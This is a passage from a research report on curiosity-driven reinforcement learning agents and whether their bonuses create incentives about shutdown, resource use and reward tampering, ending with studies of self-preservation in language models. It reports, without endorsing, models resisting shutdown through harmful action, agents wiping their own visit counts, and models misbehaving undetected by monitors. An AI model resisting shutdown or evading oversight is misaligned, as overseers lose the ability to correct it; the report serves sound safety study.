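Pham, Vaze and Chin (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Regularization*, analyse such leftover effects for a different changing bonus, which rewards an agent for the actions most typical of its own best past episodes. The bonus's weight falls to zero over training. They prove that the bonus then no longer alters the reward, but add that the decay "does not undo earlier shaped updates", so the agent doesn't become the one that training without a bonus would have produced.

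#### The convergence conjecture

Turner and Tadepalli end their paper with a conjecture that would help here. If the choices of a series of decision procedures p₁, p₂, p₃, … get closer and closer to those of a procedure p, and p favours outcomes B over outcomes A by at least n to 1 in every orbit, they expect that, "under rather mild conditions", there is a time T after which every p_t does so too. Their example is value iteration, an algorithm that gradually improves its estimates of each state's value until they settle. They would like to conclude that the effect of random starting estimates eventually disappears.

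They don't prove the conjecture or state the conditions. If it holds, it covers many fading bonuses. Any tendency that the theorems establish for the fixed task reward would then appear in an agent trained on that reward plus such a bonus, before the bonus had disappeared completely.

Part of this is easy to prove. For a finite list of rewards, an orbit has finitely many versions. If p strictly prefers A or B in every version, each of those preferences also holds for p_t from some time on. After the latest of those times, the count for p_t is the same as for p.

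Ties can break the conjecture. Suppose p is indifferent between A and B under every version of the reward, as it might be for a robot that has finished its work. The "most" claim then holds trivially for p. But if a leftover bonus slightly favours A at every time t, then every p_t favours A in every version, however long training lasts.

Near-ties cause a milder problem. Suppose a task gives one of two options, A and B, δ more reward than the other, and after t steps the leftover bonus favours A by 1/t. While 1/t is larger than δ, the robot chooses A even if B has the higher task reward. This lasts 10 steps for δ = 0.1 and 1,000 steps for δ = 0.001. So no single T works for every reward function, and the conditions would have to rule out near-ties or let T depend on the orbit.

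The conjecture also assumes that the agent's choices converge. The snapshot planner with a count bonus moves back and forth between the hall and the workshop indefinitely, so its choices may not converge to any p.

### Bonuses that leave the best policies alone

Instead of waiting for a bonus to fade, a designer can choose one whose total is the same whatever the agent does. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how. They pick any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and pay

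F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for a move from s to s′. Suppose the potential is 0 in the hall and 5 in the workshop, with γ = 0.9. Entering the workshop pays 4.5, and every further step there costs 0.5. If the robot stays for ever, the costs add up to 4.5 after discounting, and the total is zero. Every other route from the hall also totals zero, because each potential cancels against the next and only the starting one remains. Adding F therefore changes the value of every plan by the same amount and leaves the best policies as they were.

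*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that, apart from rescaling the reward, no other kind of addition is safe in every environment. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes two well-known failures of other shaping rewards. A football robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to stand beside it and vibrate, and a simulated cyclist rewarded for moving towards a goal rode in small circles.

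When a bonus has this property, the power-seeking theorems apply to the agent as they would without the bonus. The theorems' permutations apply to the task reward, and curiosity affects only how the agent learns.

#### Extending the method to curiosity

A potential that depends only on the current state can't describe curiosity, which depends on the past. Forbes and colleagues' 2024 method adds the bonus at each step until the last step of an episode, then subtracts the whole amount, adjusted for discounting. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the robot earns bonuses of 1 and 0.71 in the first two steps of a three-step episode. The method then subtracts 2.02 at the last step. Discounted to the start of the episode, that is 1.64, the same as the discounted total of the two bonuses.

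The proof requires that the bonus for a step not depend on what the agent does later. Pathak and colleagues' prediction error and random network distillation meet this condition. Empowerment, a bonus for how much the agent's actions can influence future states, usually doesn't. Empowerment is also the intrinsic reward closest to POWER, because it rewards the agent for keeping its options open.

Taking the bonus back makes early steps look good to the agent and the last step look terrible, so the agent may at first learn that places reached late in an episode are bad. The proof guarantees that a best policy will not reflect this, but it does not guarantee that a short training run will correct it. Forbes and colleagues reduce the problem by subtracting the average bonus from every step.

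Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, object that what an agent has learned doesn't lose its value when the episode ends. They define the potential over the agent's whole training history instead. They prove that if the potential has an upper limit and never falls, then for any margin ε there is a point in training after which the best policy for the combined reward is within ε of the best policy for the task. Such a potential can't keep rising by noticeable amounts, so it eventually stops favouring one policy over another.

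They tested this with 100 levers, only one of which gave a reward. When the potential was the number of different levers tried, the agent tried more levers than it did with no bonus and still settled on the rewarded lever. With a bonus for varied behaviour, it kept alternating between the rewarded lever and the others. The number of levers tried cannot exceed 100, but the running total of 1/√n bonuses has no limit, so a designer who used that total as the potential would need to cap it.

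In some tasks, the bonus leaves the best policies unchanged without any conversion. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) considers an agent that must reproduce a dictated sequence. Getting further in the sequence never lowers the total bonus, so this holds for any non-negative bonus that depends on what the agent has observed. If the task reward comes only at the end of a sequence of k tokens, γ must also be above (k − 1)/k, which is 0.9 for ten tokens.

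#### What the bonus pays at shutdown

The cancellation depends on how the bonus is defined at the end of an episode. If the episode ends at step N, a term γ^N Φ_N remains, and the agent can influence it by choosing where to stop. Marek Grzes proposed in 2017 setting the potential to zero at the end, whatever state the agent is in.

Leaving out that correction creates an incentive about shutdown. In the table, γ is 0.9, and without the correction being off pays nothing.

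| Potential | Value now | Staying on for ever pays | Uncorrected shutdown pays | Corrected shutdown pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of places visited | 10 | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| Minus the remaining uncertainty, in bits | −5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

With the uncorrected bonus in the first row, a robot would switch itself off because it loses 1 in reward for each step it stays on. With the one in the second row, it would give up as much as 5 in task reward to keep running. The corrected bonus gives neither robot a reason to prefer staying on or shutting down, so any preference comes from the task.

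#### How the guarantees fare in Montezuma's Revenge

Forbes and colleagues (2025) used the game that Turner and Tadepalli analysed to test PIES and two methods that take back the bonus. None did better than random network distillation alone, which has no guarantee. The bonuses with guarantees were worse at the exploration that makes training retargetable.

The study proposes a looser condition. Actions that are equally good for the task must stay equally good once the bonus is added, and worse actions must stay worse, but the total bonus may otherwise depend on what the agent does. Its method, ADOPS, estimates the future task reward and the future bonus separately, and corrects the bonus only where it would change which action is best. ADOPS outperformed random network distillation in the game. The guarantee holds exactly only if both estimates are exact, and a network has to learn them.

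### Which goals fit the training?

Shaping theory describes the best policy for a reward, but an agent that behaves well in training may have learned a different goal that leads to the same behaviour there. Krakovna and Kramar therefore define the training-compatible goal set as all reward vectors for which the trained agent's action is the best one in each state it visited during training.

Their example is CoinRun, a game in which the agent runs through a level to a coin. In training the coin was always at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" were both compatible with the training rewards. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Krakovna and Kramar's shutdown result, described earlier, relies on more than one goal being compatible with training, because it swaps the rewards of states the agent has never visited.

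Krakovna and Kramar define the set of compatible goals by the agent's actions, so the set can contain goals even when the reward changes during training. If a compatible goal had to reproduce the rewards instead, a workshop bonus that fell from 1 to 0.1 would leave the set empty, because no fixed reward matches both values. Suppose training ends with the robot shuttling between the hall and the workshop. A fixed reward makes that behaviour best only if it is the same in both rooms, so every compatible goal is indifferent between them. The rewards of unvisited places are still unconstrained, and the shutdown result still holds, provided the robot has learned a fixed goal.

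The robot might instead have learned to go to the places it has visited least, which fits its behaviour just as well. Both goals lead to similar behaviour in a new building at first. Later, a robot with a fixed goal settles in the best place it can reach, while a robot that seeks unfamiliar places runs out of them.

Adding visit counts to the state lets a reward vector express the second goal too. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent can't get back to any state from training, which is automatically true of a robot whose counts are higher than any in training. But their theorem also requires states to which the agent can return, and the robot is never in the same state twice because its counts keep rising. Without such states, there is nothing to swap with the off state, so the theorem is vacuous.

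Capping the visit counts at 100 restores the result only for patient agents, those with a discount factor γ above about 0.97. A robot that stays in a new place reaches a repeating state on its 100th visit, and the result holds only if the discounted number of visits to that state exceeds 1. That number is about 0.0003 at γ = 0.9 and 37 at γ = 0.99.

With the enlarged state, training also determines little about the robot's goal. If the robot never visited any place a 101st time in training, its training is compatible with goals that assign any reward to that visit, whether the bonus keeps falling, stays level or jumps back to 1.

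### Is the reward the agent's goal at all?

Krakovna and Kramar assume that training produces some goal, though not necessarily the reward. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that we shouldn't expect that goal to be the reward. In the kind of training Turner considers, reward makes a network more likely to repeat the actions that preceded it, but need not make the network pursue reward.

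Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The presses strengthen whatever in the network led to tidying, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. If the robot later works out that the button produces reward, it has no reason to seize the button, because nothing has reinforced an interest in it. An agent that cares about tidying would have a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it could change what the agent cares about.

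Turner also answers the objection that training selects for high reward by noting that it selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If the only red object in training is the goal, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects.

With a count bonus, no room keeps giving a high reward. The workshop's bonus is large at first and then shrinks to almost nothing, while unfamiliar rooms give a large bonus throughout training. By Turner's reasoning, a network that can detect unfamiliarity should develop a habit of seeking it out. The agents whose visit counts researchers had falsified behaved this way when they headed for the one cell marked as unvisited. A network with no memory and no access to the counts can't develop this habit, and its preferences among rooms may keep shifting as the bonuses shrink.

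Whether a robot seeks novelty or the bonus itself affects whether it presses the button that wipes its visit counts. An anticipating planner presses it after every third visit. According to Turner, a trained robot that had never pressed it would probably ignore it. Turner advises keeping a reward button away from an agent until the agent can foresee what pressing it would do. A curiosity bonus makes this harder because it rewards the robot for trying buttons it hasn't pressed.

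#### Replies to the argument

In the comments, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that a network which picks the actions it expects to be rewarded will tend to outperform one which tries to complete the task, so training should favour the reward-seeking network over time. Steve Byrnes, another researcher, suggested the weaker claim that an agent won't *necessarily* try to maximise reward, and stressed that agents don't explore everything. Christiano answered that incomplete exploration would plausibly teach an agent to want task completion instead of reward only if the two matched perfectly in practice, which he called an extremely strong condition. Byrnes replied that reward and task completion need only coincide in the agent's early experience. The agent may then come to want either or both, and if it mainly wants to complete the task, it may later avoid experiences that would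 change what it wants.

An added bonus rewards the agent for things unrelated to the task, so the reward differs from the task from the start. Christiano's argument is therefore stronger against the idea that a curious agent will care only about its task. It is weaker against the idea that the agent will care about novelty, because a count bonus matches novelty almost perfectly until something tampers with the counts.

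Turner has since limited the essay's claims to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without planning with a model of the world. The essay also leaves open what happens when training starts from a language model, which already has its own concepts.

In *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer gwern disputes even the limited claim with an example of two levers. A simple network with no input learns that the left lever gives reward and always pulls it. If someone stops the training and swaps the levers, the network keeps pulling left. A recurrent network has memory and can receive its past rewards as input. After a swap, it pulls the wrong lever perhaps five times and then switches, although its weights are frozen. The training algorithm is the same in both cases and does no planning, but in the second it produces a network that pursues reward.

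### What remains when training ends

Once training ends, nobody needs to compute the bonus, and its lasting effect on behavior depends on what the network can observe. For example, the robot that gets a one-off bonus of 1 for entering its off state should, at γ = 0.9, tour its ten places for about 1,000 steps and then switch itself off. Suppose training has taught it to act optimally at every stage, and engineers save copies of the network and freeze them.

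A copy without memory keeps behaving as the agent did when the engineers saved it. It tours the building forever if they saved it at step 500, and switches itself off as soon as anyone starts it if they saved it just after step 1,000. Neither copy behaves as an agent maximising the bonus over its whole life would.

If the network can see its visit counts and the software still updates them, the copy tours for about 1,000 steps and then retires. It repeats this whenever somebody restarts it with blank counts, even though it no longer receives a bonus. So it still behaves like a curious agent, and early in each run it would have the same reasons as the original to avoid shutdown.

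A network that receives its recent bonuses as input instead, as in gwern's second example, now receives only zeros. In training, a bonus below 0.1 meant that further exploration of the building was no longer worthwhile and the agent should switch off. If the copy has learned that rule, it shuts down almost at once in a building it has never explored.

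## What have curiosity-driven agents done in experiments?

Researchers ran the best-known experiments on curious agents in 2018 and 2019, mostly with video games. Some agents learned to stay alive without being rewarded for it, while others jumped off cliffs. In all of these experiments, an agent that died could start again, so death was milder than shutdown. The worked examples below are original to this report and use invented numbers.

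### Playing games without a score

In 2018, Burda and colleagues published a large study of curiosity-driven agents whose only reward was Pathak and colleagues' prediction-error bonus. It covered 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., a two-player version of Pong, two simulated robots and two versions of a three-dimensional maze. The researchers used the game scores only to judge the agents afterwards.

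They also removed the signal that normally tells the learning algorithm that a game has ended. With that signal, the algorithm treats everything after a death as worth zero, and this alone can teach an agent to survive. For example, an agent that earns 1 for every step it is alive can get a high score in the game Breakout. If the reward is negative instead, the agent will try to end the game as quickly as possible, as Martin and colleagues' theorem about negative rewards would predict. Without the signal, losing the last life only takes the agent to another screen, where it keeps earning bonuses, so death is something "to be avoided only if it is boring".

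The agents avoided dying because it sent them back to the start of the game. They had seen the start so often that the forward model predicted it well, so they received very little intrinsic reward there.

In Breakout, for example, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Each missing brick makes the pattern of remaining bricks more complicated, so the agent earns more bonus, and incidentally more points, the longer it keeps the ball in play. When it runs out of lives, the full wall comes back, which earns little bonus because the agent has seen it many times.

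Curious agents collected more game reward than a randomly acting agent in 75 per cent of the Atari games when the features came from a network that had learned to infer the agent's actions, and in 70 per cent when they came from a frozen random network. An appendix gives slightly lower figures for most of the training period, about 71 and 67 per cent. Random play is a weak baseline, and in some games, such as *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, the curious agent did worse than random. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity did so well because game designers lead players from one new thing to the next, which would mean the percentages reflect game design as much as curiosity.

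Pong shows most clearly how curiosity differs from wanting to win, because a curious agent has a reason to keep the game going but none to beat its opponent. Against the game's built-in opponent, the agent's games kept getting longer while its score levelled off, because it was maximising the number of bounces. When one curious agent controlled both paddles, the rallies became so long that they broke the Atari emulator, which started cycling through background colours and stopped responding to the agent's moves.

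The agents also learned other skills that nobody rewarded. An agent trained on 2,048 parallel copies of Super Mario Bros. discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. A simulated four-legged robot learned something like walking.

Researchers tested how noise affects a curious agent in a maze with nine rooms, where the agent started in the room furthest from the goal. Agents rewarded only for reaching the goal never found it, while agents that also had a curiosity bonus typically learned to reach it every time. When the researchers added a television that the agent could switch to a random channel, learning slowed drastically, although some agents still reached the goal consistently after much longer training.

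### What a boring restart tests

Avoiding a restart differs from avoiding shutdown. Suppose an agent earns a bonus of 1 for each step into a part of the game it has not seen and nothing elsewhere, and the game never runs out of new parts. If the agent dies, it has to replay the familiar part before it earns anything again. The table shows how much discounted bonus it loses.

| Discount factor | Value of carrying on | Loss if it must replay 50 steps | Loss if it must replay 500 steps | Loss if shutdown is permanent |
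|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 39 | 99 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 49 | 394 | 1,000 |

An agent that is restarted loses at most the bonus from the steps the restart wastes, while one that is permanently shut down loses all its future bonuses, a loss that grows without limit as the agent becomes more patient. For an impatient agent far into a game, the two losses are nearly equal, so its behaviour would look the same in either case, but for a patient agent they are far apart. An agent that goes to some trouble to avoid a restart might go to twenty times as much trouble to avoid permanent shutdown, but the experiment can't show whether it would.

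Restarting can sometimes even benefit an agent, which a permanent end cannot do in the same way. If the agent is stuck in a corner it has fully explored, and there is something new 50 steps from the start, dying is worth 61 at γ = 0.99 and staying is worth nothing.

The learning process is also different. The agents in these games died repeatedly, and training adjusted their behaviour after each death. An agent can't learn to avoid permanent shutdown this way, because it can go through it only once. It would have to foresee the loss, as the anticipating planner does, or carry over a habit from something similar, such as restarts in training.

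### Danger in Montezuma's Revenge

Burda and colleagues' other 2018 paper, on random network distillation, comes closer to testing a permanent end. Its main test is the game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must get past deadly obstacles and rewards are hundreds of steps apart. The first level has 24 rooms.

The researchers first trained agents on the curiosity bonus alone. For some agents, the return stopped at "game over", so death was worth exactly zero, as in models where an agent earns nothing after shutdown. For the others, the return continued into the next game, so the only penalty for dying was the time needed to get back to somewhere new.

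Burda and colleagues explain the difference with a player called Alice, who is attempting a tricky manoeuvre to reach what may be a secret room. If Alice treats a game over as the end of all future reward, she may become too cautious to try, but she would only have to replay the dull early part of the game.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Alice expects a total bonus of 20 if she plays safe, 50 if the manoeuvre succeeds, and 15 if she has to start again. If she gets no bonus after game over, she should try the manoeuvre only if its chance of success is above 2 in 5. If she can start again, a chance above 1 in 7 is enough.

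The agents whose returns ran across games explored more rooms and got higher scores than the agents whose returns ended with each game. This fits the idea that an agent becomes more cautious when death is final. But the researchers did not compare deaths, so the agents with the shorter returns may have explored less for some other reason. Agents with a discount factor of γ = 0.999 also found more rooms than agents with γ = 0.99, and one run reached 21 rooms.

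Burda and colleagues let the curiosity return continue from one game to the next but cut off the task return at game over. If the task return also continued, an agent could collect an easy reward near the start, get itself killed and repeat the cycle forever. They trained the network to estimate the two returns separately and added the estimates together.

| Agent | Average score in Montezuma's Revenge |
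|---|---|
| No bonus | 2,497 |
| Bonus for forward-model error | 400 |
| Random network distillation | 8,152 |
| Average human player | 4,753 |

The best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms. One longer run visited all 24 and completed the first level. The agent with the forward-model bonus did badly because it went back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated the agent's last action at random, so near a doorway the forward model could not reliably predict which room the agent would be in next, and its error stayed high, as it does with the noisy television.

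#### Dancing with skulls

Once the agent with random network distillation had collected every reward it could reliably get, it often started interacting with dangerous objects. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues saw similar behaviour in another game, *Pitfall!*.

They suggest this may happen because dangerous situations are hard to get into, so the agent has experienced them less often than safe ones and still earns a bonus for them. Their plot of the bonus during a single game supports this, since many of the spikes came when the agent narrowly escaped an enemy or lost a life.

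The same kind of bonus made agents avoid death in Breakout and risk it in Montezuma's Revenge. In both games, the agent gains from staying alive only because it can then reach new things. When the skull is among the newest things left and a mistake only means replaying the game, playing with the skull is worth the risk. An experiment in which game over also cut off future curiosity rewards could show whether agents would still play with the skull, but Burda and colleagues report this behavior only as an observation about their standard agents.

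#### Spending the keys

Montezuma's Revenge also tests whether a curious agent saves resources. The level has four keys and six doors. Any key opens any door, but each key works only once. To finish the level, the player must open two doors that stand one behind the other, and it can save keys for them only by leaving two easier-to-reach doors closed.

The agent usually spent its keys early. Burda and colleagues write that the curiosity bonus for saving keys was too small to make up for the reward the agent lost by leaving the easy doors shut, and that the agent found the right strategy only rarely and by chance.

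Discounting may be enough to explain this. Suppose that using a key on an easy door gives a reward of 10 now, while saving it would lead to a reward of 100 after 300 steps. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the later reward is worth 4.9 now, so the agent should use the key. At γ = 0.999, it is worth 74, so the agent should save the key. However, when Burda and colleagues raised the discount factor for the curiosity bonus to 0.999 in agents that also received the task reward, performance got worse.

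The power-seeking theorems mostly concern agents that choose optimally. A trained agent may fail to learn to keep an option open even when it could gain from doing so, particularly when the benefit comes hundreds of steps later. The observation is some evidence that curious agents of that generation would not hoard, but it is much weaker evidence about agents that plan well.

### Agents that avoid surprise

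*SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019) gave agents nearly the opposite goal by rewarding them for unsurprising states. The agent keeps a model of the states it has visited in the current episode, and its reward is the logarithm of the probability that this model gives to its current state.

This reward also changes as the agent learns, because each new state updates the model. The researchers dealt with this by adding the model's parameters to the agent's state, a technique Creus Castanyer and colleagues later applied to curiosity bonuses.

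In a quiet world, such an agent could get a high reward by doing nothing. Berseth and colleagues therefore chose worlds that become disordered unless the agent acts. In Tetris, pieces keep falling and fill up the board. In two scenarios from the game Doom, enemies throw fireballs at the player. A simulated humanoid slides towards a cliff, stands on a moving treadmill, or balances on a pedestal while objects fly at it.

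The agents learned to survive in every experiment, although they were not rewarded for survival. After 3,000 rounds of training, the Tetris agent played almost perfectly and never died. It did as well as an agent trained directly to avoid losing. The Doom agents learned to dodge fireballs. The humanoid learned to brace itself at the edge of the cliff and fell less often in all three settings. A full Tetris board, a fireball and a fall are unusual events for an agent that has mostly avoided them, so avoiding surprise also kept the agents alive.

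Novelty-seeking agents did the opposite in the same worlds. Berseth and colleagues tested two novelty bonuses, Pathak and colleagues' and random network distillation. In Tetris, agents trained with either bonus built increasingly varied patterns of blocks instead of clearing rows, and their scores fell over time. The humanoids jumped off the cliff and the pedestal and rolled around on the treadmill, maximising what Berseth and colleagues called "the variety (and quantity) of falls".

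Whether curiosity keeps an agent alive therefore depends on which behavior leads to new experiences. In Breakout it was playing for longer, and in the humanoid's environment it was falling, though death was not permanent in either case.

Rewards for novelty and familiarity can also complement each other, because these novelty bonuses count everything the agent has ever seen, while the *SMiRL* reward counts only the current episode. In a haunted house where enemies chase the player, the surprise-avoiding agent could reach safety only by finding a door whose position changed each time. It did not explore enough to learn this until the researchers added a count-based novelty bonus during training. It then searched for the door, accepting more surprise early on in return for much less later.

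#### Would a surprise-avoiding agent switch itself off?

Berseth and colleagues did not give their agents an off switch, but a small example suggests that the agents' survival would not carry over to agents that had one. Suppose a robot is watching the lamp that flashes red or green at random, and can switch itself off, after which it observes only darkness. It has seen five red flashes and five green ones. Its model starts with one imaginary sighting each of red, green and darkness, so it assigns the next observation a probability of 6/13 for red, 6/13 for green and 1/13 for darkness.

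| Discount factor | Total reward for watching the lamp | Total reward for darkness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −11 | −17 |
| 0.99 | −103 | −45 |

The figures are in bits. Darkness is surprising at first but becomes more familiar with every step, whereas the lamp stays unpredictable. The impatient robot keeps watching the lamp, while the patient robot accepts the initial surprise and switches itself off, much as the agent in the haunted house accepted surprise to reach the safe room.

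If being off gives a reward of zero instead, both robots switch off immediately, because every flash gives a negative reward. So the agents' survival in Tetris and Doom depended on death leading to something unfamiliar. Here too, the designer chooses the reward for being off.

*Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025), a theoretical paper, argues that agents that maximise the variety of actions and states on their future paths appear to have goals only because of a "survival instinct" implicit in how the theorist divides the whole system into actions and states.

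### Hunger, switches and irreversible choices

Very few published experiments seem to give curious agents scarce resources, a working off switch or a choice they can't undo, even in 2025 and 2026. Viteri and colleagues' alarm machine, described earlier, includes an irreversible choice, but their result is a proof about optimal policies, not an experiment with trained agents.

The most direct plan for such an experiment is in Belikov's research agenda of September 2026. Belikov wants to know whether scarcity can stop agents from "camping on a toy", and proposes a world of predators and prey in which every action uses energy. An agent's energy changes by the rule

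e_{t+1} = e_t − c(a_t) + food_t,

where c(a_t) is the cost of the action, and the result can't fall below zero or rise above a fixed maximum. Eating restores energy but gives no reward. Low energy makes the agent's movements weaker and adds random noise to them. In one suggested formula, the noise is zero at full energy, 0.69 at half energy and 2.3 at a tenth, up to a cap.

A curious agent in this world would have only an indirect reason to eat, which is that hunger makes it harder to do anything interesting. Belikov proposes measuring its average energy, how much ground it covers, how long it spends on toys, how low its energy falls before it goes after prey, and how quickly it recovers. One comparison would remove the effect of energy on movement. Another would replace moving prey with food that stays still, because an agent might chase prey for reasons unrelated to hunger.

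With this design, an agent rewarded for prediction error might earn more by starving itself. If a hungry agent stumbles at random, its forward model can't predict where it will end up, so its prediction error rises. The same stumbling would lower an empowerment bonus, which depends on how reliably actions lead to different outcomes.

The proposal would test the pursuit of resources better than it would test survival, because the suggested formula never lets an agent's strength drop below a minimum. An exhausted agent becomes slow and clumsy but does not die. Belikov's agenda contains no results yet.

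*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a different way to make agents care about food and water, by rewarding them directly for keeping their internal state stable. It treats curiosity as a complement that can help such agents explore. Running both kinds of agent in Belikov's world would help distinguish agents that eat because eating is rewarding from those that eat so they can keep exploring.

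*Artificial Agency Program* (2026) makes a broader prediction that experiments could test. If sensing, memory, computing power or the ability to act limits how fast a curious agent learns, the agent should prefer to relax whichever limit holds it back most, after allowing for the resources needed to do so. This assumes a reward for learning progress and agrees with Sun and colleagues' analysis, in which an agent values a key for what the key will let it learn. As the keys in Montezuma's Revenge show, a trained agent may not manage this even when it would help.

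*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) cites the finding that curious agents avoid dying even when death only sends them back to the start. It proposes instead giving an AI system the primary goal of shutting itself down and the secondary goal of helping the people it talks to. The system can reach its off switch only by breaking out of a restricted environment, so a system dangerous enough to break out would switch itself off. This resembles the robot with a one-off reward for entering its off state, except that the designer places the switch where only a very capable system can reach it.

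### Curiosity and self-preservation in language models

Researchers have also measured curiosity and self-preservation in large language models, but they use "curiosity" in a different sense. In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, published in November 2026, Huang, Zhang and colleagues scored 13 models on five motives that could set a model against its users' intentions. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all of which have since had successors.

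| | Curiosity | Self-preservation |
|---|---|---|
| Open test | 200 ambiguous requests; how often does the model ask for clarification? | 400 simulated missions that endanger the model; how often does it refuse to continue? |
| Indirect test | 150 choices between exploring something unknown and avoiding a safety cost | 400 dilemmas; how often does a threat to its survival make the model abandon an answer it had given consistently? |

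Curiosity scores were generally low. Self-preservation scores were in the middle of the range and differed notably from model to model.

The study does not report whether models with more curiosity also have more self-preservation. Its main correlation, 0.84, is between an overall risk score and how often the models misbehaved without being caught in simulated scenarios. That score multiplies averages for motive, capability and the ability to evade monitoring, so it can't isolate the effect of curiosity. The scenarios don't show whether the two motives are linked either, because each tests a single motive. Curiosity is the motive in five of the 20 scenarios and self-preservation in seven.

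In at least one model, Qwen3.5-27B, a fairly strong tendency towards self-preservation went with a weaker tendency to explore. Before trying to reduce the model's motives by further training, Huang and colleagues picked out those that scored above 0.3, which included self-preservation but not curiosity. A single model can't establish a pattern, and even a correlation across all 13 models would be hard to interpret. Three Qwen models scored higher on the five motives taken together when they reasoned at length before answering, so longer reasoning might raise both scores without either motive causing the other.

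None of these models is known to be optimising a curiosity bonus, so the results can't confirm or refute predictions about agents that do. The measure of curiosity is also far from novelty-seeking, since a model that asks a user to clarify an ambiguous request may just be trying to do the job properly.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review from October, finds two studies on self-preservation in language models and calls the evidence weakly positive. In one of them, Lynch and colleagues put 16 models into crises where they could resist shutdown. The models tried to preserve themselves, but they sometimes justified this by their value to the organisation, and harmful action was the only option that let them keep pursuing their goal. The review concludes that the evidence can't yet separate self-preservation as a means to an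 end from simpler reactions to the design of the scenarios. Neither study looked for quieter forms of self-preservation, such as gathering resources or taking precautions long in advance.

*Is this machine playing?* (2026) gives a capable language-model agent almost no direction, with no reward, checker or lessons that would mark some activities as worth pursuing. The paper reports that the agent's activity can resemble play and can produce knowledge that is useful later. The arguments about changing rewards don't apply to this agent, although its behavior may look like curiosity, because it has no curiosity bonus that could fade as it learns.
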